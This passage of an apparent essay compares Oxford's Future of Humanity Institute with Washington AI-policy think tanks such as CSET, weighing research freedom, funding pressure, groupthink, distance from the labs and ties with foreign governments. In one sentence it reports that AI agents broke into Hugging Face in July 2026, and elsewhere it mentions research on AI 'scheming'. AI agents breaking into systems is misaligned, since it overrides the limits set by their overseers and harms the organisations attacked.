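The neglect also affected bills that Congress might consider. Dafoe wrote that preventing extreme risks might require central control of AI development, or extensive surveillance with the power to shut projects down. He then asked how to stop a tyrant, or a tyrannical majority, from capturing those powers. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have let the president halt all frontier development in an emergency. Its critics raised the problem of abuse, but advocates had very little research to draw on about how to build an agency that could survive a bad president.

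### Was a university group freer?

FHI's researchers didn't have to teach, and they wrote on their whiteboards about interstellar war and what music would be like if time had more than one dimension. They also started early work on whether AI systems might be sentient. A researcher at CSET would have struggled to justify any of this work to a busy official.

But FHI had its own constraints. Its contracts lasted two or three years, and Sandberg guesses that only about 30% of the people it hired were offered an extension. A researcher whose next contract depended on pleasing the institute had less freedom than a tenured professor. Up to 2016, a fifth of FHI's money came from Amlin, a reinsurance company, and paid for research on risk in the insurance business.

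University rules could also stop urgent work. In 2020 Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, wanted to expand a Covid forecasting project to cover the whole world and warn of a second wave. A donor offered money to pay for outside software engineers, but the university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept, and the expansion never happened. A think tank could probably have hired the engineers in a few weeks.

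Researchers who moved from Oxford to Washington already depended on a main donor, since Open Philanthropy was FHI's main funder. The move did make them dependent on access to officials, who may stop calling a think tank that annoys them. The evidence that this silenced anyone is weak. Toner called the government's chip strategy muddled, and RAND published a finding that undercut its own warning about biological attacks. But both had secure positions, and a first-year fellow in a senator's office might be more careful.

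The stronger evidence concerns work that donors might not welcome. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, one of the Washington researchers who stayed anonymous to protect their funding complained that the field had "skipped entirely over" research into whether the risk was real. Deborah Raji at Berkeley, Nancy Connell at Rutgers and Robin Hanson at George Mason criticised the same network under their own names. This pattern is what one would expect if a university post makes criticism safer, though a reporter's interviewees are not a proper sample.

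Universities also face pressure from money. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who think that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. Conditions inside the companies sound worse. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. A policy researcher who left a San Francisco laboratory for CSET would probably have gained freedom to publish.

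### Did academic scrutiny protect the field from groupthink?

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, treat people drawn together by effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk as one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine how it forms and spreads its beliefs through web forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, picks a career on the community's advice, and then reads its forums after work at a technology company. Such a person might hear the same argument from many people and mistake the repetition for independent evidence.

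On this account, moving to Washington could spread the community's beliefs without testing them. Ahmed and colleagues argue that having members throughout industry, academia and policy organisations keeps the community influential in the debate about AI. The worry about untested beliefs is fair for a fellowship that recruits on LessWrong, but it applies less to CSET, whose mostly unconvinced staff were probably a tougher audience for an argument about superintelligence than FHI's visitors were.

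Being at a university hadn't prevented the problem. FHI itself helped start the blog that LessWrong grew out of. Peer review might have slowed the work and caught some weak arguments, but the community was already doing much of its thinking online. And how people came to believe something doesn't determine whether it is true. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 is better evidence about loss of control than what anyone was reading.

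Defenders of the move can also reply that academic work, however well tested, reached few people with power. This was largely true of Congress before 2023 but less true of Britain, where FHI co-wrote a 2021 report on the country's resilience to extreme risks. A government minister praised the report in a speech, and several of FHI's junior researchers spent time in government advising on technology.

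### What do policy staff miss by living far from the laboratories?

The best models are closed to almost everyone except their developers, and news about them is soon out of date. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like "three years in the rest of the world". According to Transformer, nearly every safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends in the field's offices or the leading laboratories. These researchers can hear over dinner that a result has worried people, but an analyst in Washington has to wait until the company publishes a paper its lawyers have approved.

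Living near AI companies doesn't guarantee access, since some of their employees say they have little more of it than academics do. Federal testers in Washington, meanwhile, have examined unreleased models. Transformer warns that Bay Area researchers, funders and company staff, who work in the same few buildings and sometimes live together, may mistake groupthink for truth. It cites a paper comparing research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language studies of about 50 years ago, in which researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour. Analysts in Washington, 2,400 miles away, have fewer friends in the Bay Area who might be upset by such criticism.

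In November 2026, after attending an event called Takeoff, ethanelasky complained that he and many others in the Bay Area treated Washington as beyond their control. Their discussions of competition between the laboratories would end with someone saying that more regulation was needed, as if nobody present could affect its content. Yet staffers working on AI safety bills wanted to hear from safety researchers, especially current and former laboratory employees. He estimated that reading the bills and meeting with a local office would take several hours.

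This is one person's impression, and the post doesn't count such meetings, but it is plausible. Congress had reacted far more strongly to Jacob Coxon, who had worked at two laboratories, than to most policy experts. The draft rules that might bar METR from evaluating models are also the kind of mistake that someone who knows the evaluators would notice at once. With a professional policy staff in Washington, engineers in Berkeley could assume politics was someone else's job.

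### Did a security base make it harder to talk to foreigners?

FHI could present itself to foreign governments as a group of philosophers. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in 2015. Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office and contributed to the UN's 2020 Human Development Report. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, quoted Ord's book on existential risk to the General Assembly.

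A Chinese scientist would have good reason to be warier of CSET than of FHI, because CSET's founders had intelligence backgrounds and its former staff had a part in the chip controls. CSET's staff probably read far more Chinese documents than FHI's did, but reading documents is not the same as getting the people who wrote them to talk. This wariness is an inference from who the people were, and confirming it would take evidence such as a record of declined invitations.

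Dafoe thought an agreement on AI would be more likely if, among other conditions, the parties already trusted each other, could check compliance quickly, and would lose little if the other side cheated. In 2018 he counted the fairly cooperative relationship between China and the West as a point in favour. Toner attributes the breakdown of that relationship to Taiwan rather than to anything AI researchers did, though the chip controls that followed probably made it worse.

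Among European researchers, the field's ties to the Bay Area may have done more damage than its ties to the Pentagon. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes Roel Dobbe, who studies system safety at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, as saying that he no longer wanted to call his work "AI safety" because "it's a tainted word now". He blamed effective altruists and the technology billionaires who funded them. He first came across the movement as a student at Berkeley, about five years before CSET opened.
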